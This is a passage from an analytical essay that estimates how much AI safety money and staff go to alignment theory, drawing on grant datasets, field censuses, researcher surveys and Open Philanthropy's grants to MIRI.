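| The same, with company spending added | $19.6M | $630M | 3.1% |
| McAleese's four funds and two gifts, broad count | $21.1M | $450.6M | 4.7% |
| The same, with company spending added | $21.1M | $630M | 3.3% |
| 79-entry dataset, half of the two British programmes | $54M | $763.6M | 7.1% |
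| 79-entry dataset, all of the two British programmes | $108M | $763.6M | 14.1% |

In these records, the narrow share was about 3–4% up to 2024, and the broad share was somewhere between 3% and 14% up to mid-2026. The lower broad estimates are based on a few named grants, and the highest counts two mixed programmes as pure theory. About 5% is a reasonable guess for the broad share before the British funding, but a careful reading of all the grants could easily double that estimate.

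The dollar amount matters more than the percentage for a research programme that needs a minimum level of funding. The theory money in McAleese's examples comes to $21.1M, nearly all of it from two gifts to MIRI. MIRI's budget was about $7.5M a year at one point, so the gifts could have funded it for about two and a half years. That is enough to maintain a small team, but not to pay for both theory and a large engineering effort to bring the results into frontier models. The critics' description of the sums as small fits this period well.

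### How the choice of total changes the answer

Theory's apparent share of the money also depends on what is counted as "AI safety". There are three totals for Open Philanthropy in 2024. One count of its grants database gives about $28M for technical safety, while the organisation's own figure was about $50M. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168M, but this covers security and field-building as well as technical safety. A $5M theory grant would be 18% of the first total, 10% of the second and 3% of the third.

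The early years have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9M in 2017. Open Philanthropy's own total for technical safety that year was $43.2M. Most of the difference comes from a single $30M general-support grant to OpenAI, which someone could reasonably spread over several years or leave out. A $1M theory grant in 2017 was therefore 11% or 2% of the money, depending on which total is used.

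Throughout the records, the classification of one large grant can change the estimate of theory's share far more than errors in sorting dozens of small ones. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67M but its median was only $257,000, so a few very large grants account for much of the money.

SFF's yearly totals also vary between records. The 79-entry dataset has $42.3M for 2023 and $24.0M for 2024, while SFF's own chart has $33M and $41M. The two-year totals are closer, at about $66M and $74M, so some of the difference may come from assigning the same grants to different years. Adding up several years avoids part of this problem but hides sudden changes.

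### What one grant did to the share in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $351M to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. That year it also announced a $40M call for technical safety proposals. If all $40M had gone to theory, it would have equaled 11% of the 2025 commitments. If a tenth had, which is more plausible, the share would have been about 1%. Coefficient Giving committed another $352M in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1B for that year.

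In July 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160M to Resolution. The grant equals 21% of all the money in the 79-entry dataset, which ends just before it. If the grant and the two British programmes are counted entirely as theory, adding the grant to the dataset raises the broad share from 14% to 29%. If half of each is counted as theory, the share rises from 7.1% to 14.5%. The grant is also more than seven times the $21.1M of theory money in McAleese's examples.

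The 21% figure looks high partly because the dataset is so incomplete. The grant is only 5.7% of the $2.8B in Trace. Not all of it is for theory, since Resolution will also run experiments, buy computing power and pass some of the money on to other researchers. The grant also covers work in future years, so comparing it with grants spent long ago makes theory look better funded than it has been.

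A comparison with other commitments from the same year avoids some of these problems. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected giving in 2026 for 13 funders, with Manifund's own estimates where the funders have not published a figure. The amounts add up to about $1.85B, although some money appears twice because funders give through each other. Coefficient Giving has also made an initial grant of $10M to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If his institute and Resolution both counted entirely as theory, the broad share of the year's money would be

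$$\frac{160+10}{1852}=9.2\%$$

Counting half of each gives 4.6%. Including smaller theory grants would raise both figures, and including company and government spending, which Manifund's total leaves out, would lower them. So even after the largest safety grant in Coefficient Giving's history, theory's share of new commitments may be no higher than it was before 2025. The total has grown so fast that a much larger theory budget can still be a similar share of it.

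These are commitments over different lengths of time. Redwood Research, which does mostly empirical work such as AI control, has more than $70M from Coefficient Giving for two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has $68M for three years. A fair estimate of annual spending would divide each grant by the number of years it covers. Doing this only for Resolution's money would understate theory's share.

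The narrow share for 2026 is even harder to estimate. One identifiable source is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them. Corrigibility is an old problem in agent foundations, although some grantees may study it in other ways. Manifund reports that the fund had given $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants and another $75,000 in prizes. The total is about 0.01% of the money expected for the year. The real narrow share must be higher, since SFF and others also fund individual theorists, but these figures give no sign that agent foundations has grown along with Resolution. A funder could point to a rising broad share while the narrow share stays flat or falls.

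Some of the biggest sums have no public breakdown. Manifund expects $250M from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", the programme that includes model safety. If a tenth of that money went to theory, the $25M would exceed all the theory money in McAleese's examples.

As of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public database did not include the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research or Tsimerman's institute. These grants total at least $240M, about as much as everything the database listed for 2026 under the fund that makes most of Coefficient Giving's AI grants. The gap matters even more for theory, because anyone who calculated theory's share from the database alone would miss the year's largest theory grant and could conclude that almost nothing had changed.

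## What counts of researchers and papers show

Unlike grant records, staff counts can include a theorist no matter who pays the salary. McAleese compiled his census, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in September 2025. He found organisations through web searches, an AI research tool and data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He estimated the number of staff at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses.

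McAleese first counted 620 FTE in technical AI safety. He revised this to 604, at 67 active organisations, after a reader noticed that he had listed Apart Research twice. The revision barely changes theory's share. With closed organisations left out, the 8 people in agent foundations are still 1.3% of the total, and the broad share is now 2.2%, or 3.5% with Timaeus. By comparison, the groups he labels "interpretability" have 122 people and those he labels "evals" have 100.

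MIRI used to be the largest agent-foundations group in the table, with 10 people. McAleese marks its technical research as closed in 2024 and lists MIRI again among advocacy organisations, with five people. If those 10 researchers were still active, the narrow share would be 2.9%. MIRI's change of direction alone removed more than half of the agent-foundations staff in the table.

The table also gives a rough idea of the longer trend. It lists 110 people at organisations founded by 2017, and 12 of them (11%) are in agent foundations. On these figures, agent foundations lost a third of its people by 2025 while the whole field grew more than fivefold. But McAleese assumes that each organisation has had the same number of staff since it was founded, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as early as 2010. One reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people in the world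 then worked on catastrophic risks from AI, while McAleese's model has about 50. If the early totals are too high and MIRI's 10 is about right for 2017, theory's share has fallen from more than 11%.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions keep raising his counts for past years, and suggested that he may be undercounting the present field by 50–100%. If the field is twice as large as he thinks and none of the people he missed work on agent foundations, the narrow share is 0.7%. If he missed eight agent-foundations researchers and nobody else, it is 2.6%. The share would reach 5% only if he had missed about 24 agent-foundations researchers, three times as many as he found. That is possible, because independent researchers are easy to overlook, but the share would still be small.

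### Staff by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts people by what they work on instead of where they work. It divides the field into about 70 research agendas and estimates the staff of most of them, so its theory section can include theorists at large organisations. The estimates for eight of that section's nine agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. The ninth, agent foundations, has no estimate.

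The first edition of the review, from 2023, has estimates for some of the same work:

| Research agenda | FTE in 2023 | FTE in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI) | 2 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | 2 | 1–10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory (formal predictions of how advanced AI will act) | 3 | 1–10 |
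| ARC's heuristic arguments | no estimate | 1–10 |
| Formal guarantees | 6 | 10–100 |
| Learning dynamics, including Timaeus | 10 | 10–50 |

Most of the apparent growth in the numbers could come from changes in how the reviewers counted. In 2023 they mostly gave single figures, often with a question mark, and in 2025 they mostly gave wide ranges. The 2023 estimates for natural abstractions, behaviour alignment theory and learning dynamics all fall within the 2025 ranges. The estimate for formal guarantees rose even using the lowest 2025 figure, but the 2023 figure covers two specific projects, while the 2025 entry covers a wider set of groups.

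The reviewers also searched harder. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 200 in 2023, and Arb Research attributes the increase to both a better search and a larger field. The categories also changed, from many agendas built around a particular person or group in 2023 to agendas sorted more by type of solution in 2025. The 2023 theory section included 11 people at the start-up Conjecture, who planned to build AI that imitates human reasoning, and 22 people at two groups that study cooperation between AI systems. Neither kind of work is in the 2025 theory section.

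Taking out those 33 people and the 6 working on formal guarantees leaves 28–32 theorists in 2023. The 2025 range is 14–73, so the number could have halved or doubled between the two editions. The comparison is also uneven, because the 2023 figure excludes ARC and the 2025 figure excludes the agent-foundations entry.

Adding up agendas also counts some people more than once. The 2025 review lists Abram Demski under both agent foundations and tiling agents, the study of how an AI could modify itself without losing its goals. It lists John Wentworth under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory. The eight agendas therefore probably have fewer theorists than the sum of the estimates. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so the figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

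The review is more useful for comparing theory with other work aimed at the worst case. For each agenda, the reviewers guess how difficult a version of alignment it is meant for. In their worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people successfully on the first attempt. They put several theory agendas in this category, along with the reverse engineering of neural networks, in which researchers try to work out the algorithm a trained model is running. They estimate that 100–200 people work on reverse engineering, more than the upper estimate for the eight theory agendas combined.

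The small number of theorists therefore doesn't mean that few people are preparing for a world where alignment is hard. A funder who believes in reverse engineering models could count interpretability research as part of a hedge, although critics doubt that it can reliably detect a deceptive system. If the critics are right, most of the people working on the worst case would be no help in that world.

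### A dispute over who works on alignment

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett tried to list the people working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Their post, *PSA*, names ARC, parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and debate, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. It also includes a newly announced group called Sequent as a probable entry, and the list ends with two question marks.

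Nguyen and Barnett leave most of the field out of their count because they treat capability evaluations, risk assessments, AI control, policy work and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour as indirect. They say research on how misalignment arises should perhaps count in part, and acknowledge that making current models behave well might help with later ones. They don't call this division of labour a mistake, and point out that neither of them works on alignment. After readers objected, they changed the original title, which they considered unnecessarily provocative, and added that they had no strong opinion on exactly which work should count.

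Nguyen and Barnett's list and McAleese's census both make the theory community look tiny, but for partly different reasons. Nguyen and Barnett's post doesn't name Dovetail Research, CORAL or Orthogonal, the three groups that make up McAleese's whole narrow count, although it may include their staff among the "scattered people". Someone from CORAL replied that it works on alignment too. The post does list DeepMind's theorists, but the census doesn't show them separately because McAleese gives all of DeepMind a single label. ARC is the only theory group that both sources name. Combining the two lists would give a larger number than either one, but probably still only tens of people.

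One reply's estimate that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work" includes those who study how to supervise models on tasks that humans can't easily check, how models generalise from their training, what happens inside them, and how they behave when testers try to provoke failures. Its writer thinks that excluding this research because it might not work at every level of capability would stretch the definition of alignment too far.

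These estimates are compatible. The reply does not claim that Nguyen and Barnett overlooked hundreds of theorists, and it describes ARC's research as some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties. It agrees that incremental improvements have attracted far more investment than methods meant to work however capable AI becomes, and says that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community predictably underrate the more foundational work. Its reason, which is close to the case for a hedge, is that there is a real chance that other methods will break down if AI progress suddenly accelerates, or that they will never work particularly well.

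So the dispute is mainly about what to count, and even the narrower definition is hard to apply consistently. Another reader asked why the list included debate. Debate produces a training signal, which does not align a system without further assumptions or techniques, and the reader thought debate clearly can't scale indefinitely. The reader also distinguished methods that should work for AI of any capability from methods that only have to work for the first superintelligent systems. The second kind could be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. Someone who accepts this would count many more of the people working on today's models.

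The dispute over counts also rests partly on a factual disagreement that a headcount can't settle, about how much of what researchers learn from current models will carry over to much stronger ones. For judging insurance, Nguyen and Barnett's narrower definition is closer to what a funder needs, because it leaves out most work on current models, which may not help in the hard world. But it is still too strict if experiments on misaligned models help theorists choose realistic assumptions. A few hundred people may be doing alignment research, but a funder can't assume that all of them would be useful in the hard world.

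### Staff inside companies, part-time work and quality

McAleese estimates that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 technical safety staff between them. He based the figures partly on the companies' published research, so unpublished work is easy to miss. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than McAleese's estimate of 30. If five of those 30 worked on agent foundations, the narrow share would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%.

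Counting company staff can also lower the share. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour during and after training. That is nearly as many people as McAleese finds in the entire field. If they all count as safety researchers and none is already in his census, the narrow share falls to 0.7%. The 2023 edition of the review put this group at about 1,000. AI companies are unlikely to have halved it in two years, so the difference is probably due to a change in who was counted.

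Part-time work makes small fields hard to count. The 2023 review gives one FTE to research on the boundaries between agents and their environment, but names three people, only one of whom it describes as full-time. A professor who spends one day a week on alignment would add 0.2 FTE to a perfect count, but nothing to a census that lists only safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley told McAleese that he had counted 10 FTE there instead of about 18, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that. As with grants, this affects the broad count most.

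The total of 604 also includes people who may do little research of their own. McAleese counts 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, which provides office space for safety researchers. Removing these 38 people would raise the narrow share only from 1.3% to 1.4%.

A headcount also can't show whether the researchers are any good or are working on the right problem. One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noted that the number of people needed can vary widely, from Newton working out the law of gravitation alone to the roughly 400,000 people of the Apollo programme. The commenter suggested that the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers according to a ChatGPT estimate, was a fairer comparison for AI safety. By that standard the whole field is short of people, so moving some into theory would leave gaps elsewhere.

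### Papers and events

Theory makes up a larger share of publications than of staff. The 2025 review lists about 825 outputs under its agendas and companies, and 65 of these, or 8%, are in the theory section. Adding the entries for debate and formal guarantees, which include some experiments, brings the total to 76, or 9%. The entry for agent foundations alone has 10, or 1.2%, which is very close to its share of staff in McAleese's census. Adding tiling agents, the learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions and the other entries about agents and their goals raises that narrower count to 56, or 7%.

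This does not mean that theorists are several times as productive as other researchers, because an output can be a paper with a new theorem or a short blog post. One of the agent-foundations outputs is a report on a fellowship programme. Some outputs also appear under more than one agenda. For example, the reviewers list one essay, on keeping AI aligned while it improves itself, under both tiling agents and the supervision of AI systems by other AI systems.

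The search method could overrepresent or underrepresent theory. The reviewers went through every post from the year on the Alignment Forum, a website where many theorists publish informally, so those theorists' work was easy to find. For academic papers, they searched titles and abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and added everything by about 120 known safety researchers. This would miss a useful result by a mathematician outside that group if the paper's title and abstract used none of those terms. Arb Research says the review mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about, so early conceptual work is probably underrepresented.

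A longer record suggests that theory has become much less prominent. The researcher who compiled the 79-entry grant dataset also logged 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, an important paper or a change of strategy. Among events other than grants, the share classed as "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026.

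The percentages are misleading because the first period has nine events and the last has 82. Foundations and strategy fell from six events to about five, but the first period lasted nine years and the last two and a half, so the category's events per year rose from about 0.7 to 2. The category is also much wider than alignment theory. It includes forecasting, and most of its six early events were the founding of institutes that study global risks in general. Work on supervising very capable AI, where much of the complexity theory belongs, is classified as technical safety.

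The researcher warns that the number of events reflects how thoroughly each period was searched, not how much happened in it. The search covered recent years far more thoroughly, which would inflate the last period's total and could distort its mix of events. The log has only one agent foundations event after 2021, MIRI's move away from technical research in 2024, but researchers kept publishing papers on the subject. Other areas grew much faster. The researcher counted 34 papers on the inner workings of neural networks in 2020 and 657 in 2025, so theory's share would have shrunk even if theorists had published several times as much.

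## How large researchers say the theory share should be

Theory gets little of the field's money and staff, but neither optimists nor pessimists about alignment appear to have published a target share for it. Researchers have rated how promising theory is, and some have argued for more or less of it, but turning these opinions into a budget requires assumptions they rarely state.

### How experts rate theory

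*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected the most detailed ratings. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on those areas, to rate them. Only 53 (about 10%) did. Roughly half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits.

Respondents chose topics they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements about each area within those topics, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings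 to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

One topic was "theoretical foundations and provable safety", and its six areas all ranked in the bottom half:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
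| Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Causal incentives (what an AI's objective gives it reason to do) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 71 |
| Control theory (keeping physical systems stable) | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 72 |

The six areas have an average promise score of 10.7, compared with 13.7 for all 76 areas. Most of the top-ranked areas involve evaluating and monitoring AI systems. Debate, which belongs in the broad count of theory, did better than the six, ranking 32nd. Four areas of deep learning theory, which overlap with learning theory, ranked 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th, but only three people rated each of them.

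Even the theory areas with more ratings have uncertain ranks. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, and they disagreed more than the raters of any other area. Both of the area's average scores have a standard error (how far an average might be off by chance) of about 0.5. Raising both scores by that much would move the area from 45th to about 18th, and lowering both by the same amount would move it to about 64th.

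### Why a ranking of promise is not a budget

If a funder divided its budget among the ranked areas in proportion to their promise scores, the six theory areas would get 6.2%. If it funded only the top 15 areas, theory would get nothing. The 6.2% also depends on how O'Brien and colleagues divided the field. If they had split embedded agency into two areas with the same score, theory would get about 7%, even though nobody's opinion of theory would have changed.

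The ratings also concern only the next $10M. The top-ranked area might run out of good projects after that, while the area in 45th place could make good use of $100M. To set a share, a funder needs to know how quickly the benefit of additional funding falls as each area grows.

Most respondents also did not compare theory with the alternatives. Mostly different people rated embedded agency and tests for biological weapons risk, and one group may have been stricter than the other. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own areas.

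The ratings are even less useful for judging theory as a hedge. A respondent who gives the hard world a 10% chance could reasonably rate theory as unimportant, even if nothing else would help in that world. A funder who wants insurance would also need respondents to rate theory on the assumption that current methods have failed.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking respondents to consider a budget of $10M over two years may have put long-term research at a disadvantage. If theory needs more than $10M to make much progress, a respondent could rate it as intractable and still support a much larger programme. They think eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, probably needs a larger programme lasting several years. Respondents rated it 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability. The budget and time limit can't fully explain theory's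 low ranking, though, because all six areas in the table also scored below 4 for importance, which respondents rated without any budget in mind.

### Surveys that come closer to asking about budgets

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results of AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. The company recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, so there is no response rate. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how promising they found various research directions. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory, including provably safe architectures and corrigibility.

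The directions came from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of Arb Research's review. Its theory group also includes cooperation between AI systems, so the low rating covers more than worst-case theory.

The same researchers generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem or covered the plausible approaches well. So someone can find theory less promising than interpretability and still think the field does too little theory. Berg and colleagues warn against concluding from the ratings that theorists should switch to interpretability. They suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular partly because progress there is quicker and easier to measure. But AE Studio pursues neglected approaches that it would mostly classify as theory, so it has an interest in this interpretation.

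In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) asked attendees whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks "on the current margin". They published results for the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, but no response rate. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), answers averaged −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power. Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

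Neither question separated theory from experiments, so an attendee who wanted to spend less on technical safety could still have wanted a larger share of that spending to go to theory. One critic also pointed out that the first question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed total and voted to cut something.

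Attendees who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the problem of misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This doesn't show what either group thinks about theory, because AI arriving sooner would make misalignment more urgent but also leave theorists less time to produce something developers can use.

A survey could ask about the theory share more directly. An earlier survey of leaders in effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, told respondents to assume that AI safety received 30% of the movement's resources and asked what percentage it should receive over the next year or two. A similar question about theory would have to state the current share, which count it comes from, and whether it means money or staff. The survey would be more useful if it also asked how likely respondents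 think the hard world is.

### What a target share assumes

Since there are no published targets to compare, it helps to work out what someone would have to believe to choose one. With $p$ again the probability of the hard world, suppose that only theory helps there, where each doubling of its budget adds $a$ points to the chance of success. Suppose also that only other safety work helps in the easy world, where each doubling of its budget adds $e$ points. The theory share that gives the best overall chance of success is then

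$$s=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)e}$$

If a doubling is equally useful in both cases, theory's best share is simply the probability of the hard world. A funder who puts that probability at 30% should then spend 30% of the money on theory. To justify a much smaller share, the funder must think that extra money for theory achieves much less. The table gives the value of $a$ as a percentage of $e$ that would make each share the best one:

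| Target share | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 47% | 12% | 5% |
| 20% | 225% | 58% | 25% |
| 50% | 900% | 233% | 100% |

A funder who wants a 5% share and gives the hard world a 30% chance must therefore think that doubling theory's budget does about an eighth as much good in the hard world as doubling the rest does in the easy world. That belief is fairly pessimistic about theory, though not absurd. A more optimistic funder, with $p=0.1$, can want the same 5% while thinking that doubling theory's budget does almost half as much good by the same comparison.

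The formula assumes diminishing returns. If theory instead achieves little below some minimum level of funding, the funder should first estimate that minimum in dollars, because even a well-chosen percentage of a small budget could achieve almost nothing. The formula also overstates theory's best share if experiments on current models would help in the hard world, as many empirical researchers believe.

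### The beliefs behind different positions

In an online exchange in 2022, one researcher expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, both in hours and in credit for reducing the danger. Even among people with a similar view of the problem, the researcher was more excited about those running experiments. So the preference for a small theory share seems to come more from a low opinion of what theory achieves than from confidence that alignment is easy. The main exception to the researcher's preference for experiments was ARC's research, and the researcher disclosed being married to ARC's founder.

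The researcher also compared the early work that identified the alignment problem to a founding chief executive, who ends up with about 10% of a company once it has grown large. This may be the nearest thing to a published number, but it describes credit for past work rather than how much a funder should spend now.

Another participant replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside transparency research, but was more open to the idea that empirical work would matter in the long run. People can therefore agree that theory will end up as a small share of all alignment work and still disagree about the next grant. Christiano expected applied spending to end up orders of magnitude larger than theoretical spending, but that doesn't determine how to divide spending now either. If he meant at least 100 times larger,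 theory's final share would be below 1%, but its share could be far higher while researchers are still looking for a method.

A pessimist who commented on *PSA* accepted that theory has a poor record when nobody can test it, but argued that testing alignment methods on a superintelligent system requires first building something that could kill everyone. The commenter preferred research that probably won't work to research that ends in disaster. With $p$ close to 1, this view leads to a very high theory share even if theory achieves little. At $p=0.99$, for example, the best share is 91% when doubling theory's budget does only a tenth as much good as doubling the rest.

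Other commenters disagreed about how much theory can achieve without experiments. One claimed that nearly every science began with trial and error, and that the designers of the atomic bomb needed measurements they could not derive from theory. Another thought that engineers could have built the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft with very few experiments, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but could never have built them by trial and error alone. If alignment is similar, theory could work in the hard world but would need far more money than it has had, which supports the critics' complaint about small budgets. Both sides' examples came from physics and engineering, where theorists could usually test their ideas eventually.

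The essay *Agent foundations* gives a more hopeful comparison. Alan Turing worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one, and physicists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. The essay asks for "a lot of help", which suggests that its author expects more people to speed up progress. One sceptic compared alignment to reaching the moon within 100 years of starting from ancient Greek technology. In that comparison, agent foundations is like the mathematics that eventually led to calculus, which is good to have in a portfolio but takes far too long. This sceptic could support a permanent theory budget without counting on it as insurance, because the results would come too late.

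*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI systems doing empirical alignment research could also help people automate conceptual research. A funder who accepts this could keep theory's share low now and expand it once those systems exist. This works only if the systems arrive in time and people can trust their work, which is least likely if alignment is hard. Attendees at the 2026 leaders' meeting disagreed about whether automated alignment research is a real strategy.

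A survey question about "theory" would miss people who want more of one kind of theory and less of another. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses strong doubts about abstract work on decision theory, but also warns that using weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones "really shouldn't be our only plan". That approach could leave developers unsure whether a system is safe, so that they either gamble on releasing it or hold back a safe one. Someone with both views might want the broad share to rise and the narrow share to fall.

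### Three different demands

People who want more money for theory could mean that it should get more than it gets now, that it should always get a certain percentage, or that funders should pay for every good theorist they can find. Suppose the field spends $500M a year, including $25M on theory, and its total then doubles to $1B. A theory budget of $30M would satisfy someone who wanted more dollars, but theory's share would fall from 5% to 3%. Keeping the share at 5% would take $50M. If funders can find 60 good theorists at $400,000 each, hiring all of them would cost $24M, or 2.4% of the total.

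Most of the public arguments make only the first demand. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a donor's $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The donor thought the grant was worthwhile partly because large funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. This argument from neglect assumes that the next dollar does more good where there are few others, so it fits diminishing returns better than a threshold. It also gets weaker as other donors arrive, and it doesn't establish when they should stop giving.

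A long reply to *PSA* calls foundational work underrated and likewise asks for more investment without naming an amount. The reply adds that incremental work naturally looks more attractive as AI improves, because the practical problems get closer. If so, funders may keep shifting money away from theory even if their opinion of the hard world hasn't changed.

A fixed percentage would protect theory from that drift, but it is hard to justify if the total budget changes quickly. The formula gives the same best share for every budget only because it assumes that each doubling of spending is worth the same at any size. If theory needs a minimum amount of funding to be useful, a funder might want to give it a large share of a small budget, to reach that minimum, and a smaller share of a large one.

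Theory's share of a field's spending can also differ from its share of the staff. One commenter noted that mathematical alignment work is probably very cheap compared with work that needs programmers and computing power. If a theorist costs $200,000 a year and an empirical researcher costs $600,000 including computing, a field in which 10% of researchers are theorists spends only 3.6% of its money on them. For theorists to receive 10% of the money, they would have to make up a quarter of the researchers.

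A funder who pays for every good theorist doesn't have to choose a percentage, but does have to decide who counts as good. Under a strict standard, this might cost a few million dollars, and even an optimist could support it as long as each theorist did more good than the same money would elsewhere. A looser standard could cost many times that. The leaders who met in 2026 broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent more than money. If that is also true of theory, a higher target share would not by itself produce more research, because there would be too few theorists to fund.

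## One small budget over time: Open Philanthropy and MIRI

A funder who doubts that theory will work can still pay for some of it and wait for results, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI from 2016. Both organisations published unusually frank accounts of the money and the research. MIRI had existed since 2000 but made technical research its main work only in 2013, starting with agent foundations.

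### The grants

Before its first grant, Open Philanthropy tried to find out how relevant agent foundations was to the dangers of advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made. MIRI picked five recent results that it considered especially good. Four technical advisers (including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

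The reviewers mostly found the results nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could do such work. Open Philanthropy concluded from its advisers' discussion that the total output was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind today's language models. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its staff. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work, and Open Philanthropy had no quick way to tell good theory from bad.

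Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite what it called "strong reservations". It turned down a larger option of about $1.5M a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because its own verdict might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches, and thought it useful for some people to concentrate on how standard methods could go wrong, which comes closest to the case for a hedge. Other reasons had little to do with whether alignment turns out to be hard, such as recognizing MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and compensating it for the time its staff had spent on the review.

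Open Philanthropy thought any grant to MIRI from nothing to $1.5M a year was defensible. It chose the amount it felt best signalled its attitude to MIRI, so the size of the grant reflected its opinion of the organisation more than an estimate of what the research needed.

Three larger grants for general support followed:

| Date | Amount | Main stated reason | Compared with MIRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
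| August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | The negative review might be wrong, and the field needed more people and approaches | About 25% |
| October 2017 | $3.75M over three years | A very positive review of one result, logical induction | Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half |
| February 2019 | $2.65M over two years, including money added that November | Similar pros and cons to before, with a committee setting the amount | A third to a half in 2019, counting a year's share of the 2017 grant |
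| February 2020 | $7.70M over two years | The same | About 60%, counting the rest of the 2019 grant |

The four grants total $14.6M. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work in AI safety.

The reviewer who prompted the 2017 increase was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

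From 2019 a committee of staff and outside advisers set the amounts. Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the funder was very uncertain about the right amounts and felt it was not vetting these organisations as well as it would like. It adds that individual donors sometimes seemed to think the funder's investigations had gone deeper than they had. This is some evidence of false reassurance among other donors about the quality of the vetting. But Open Philanthropy itself had published its doubts about MIRI's research and never claimed that the grants protected anyone from the hard world.

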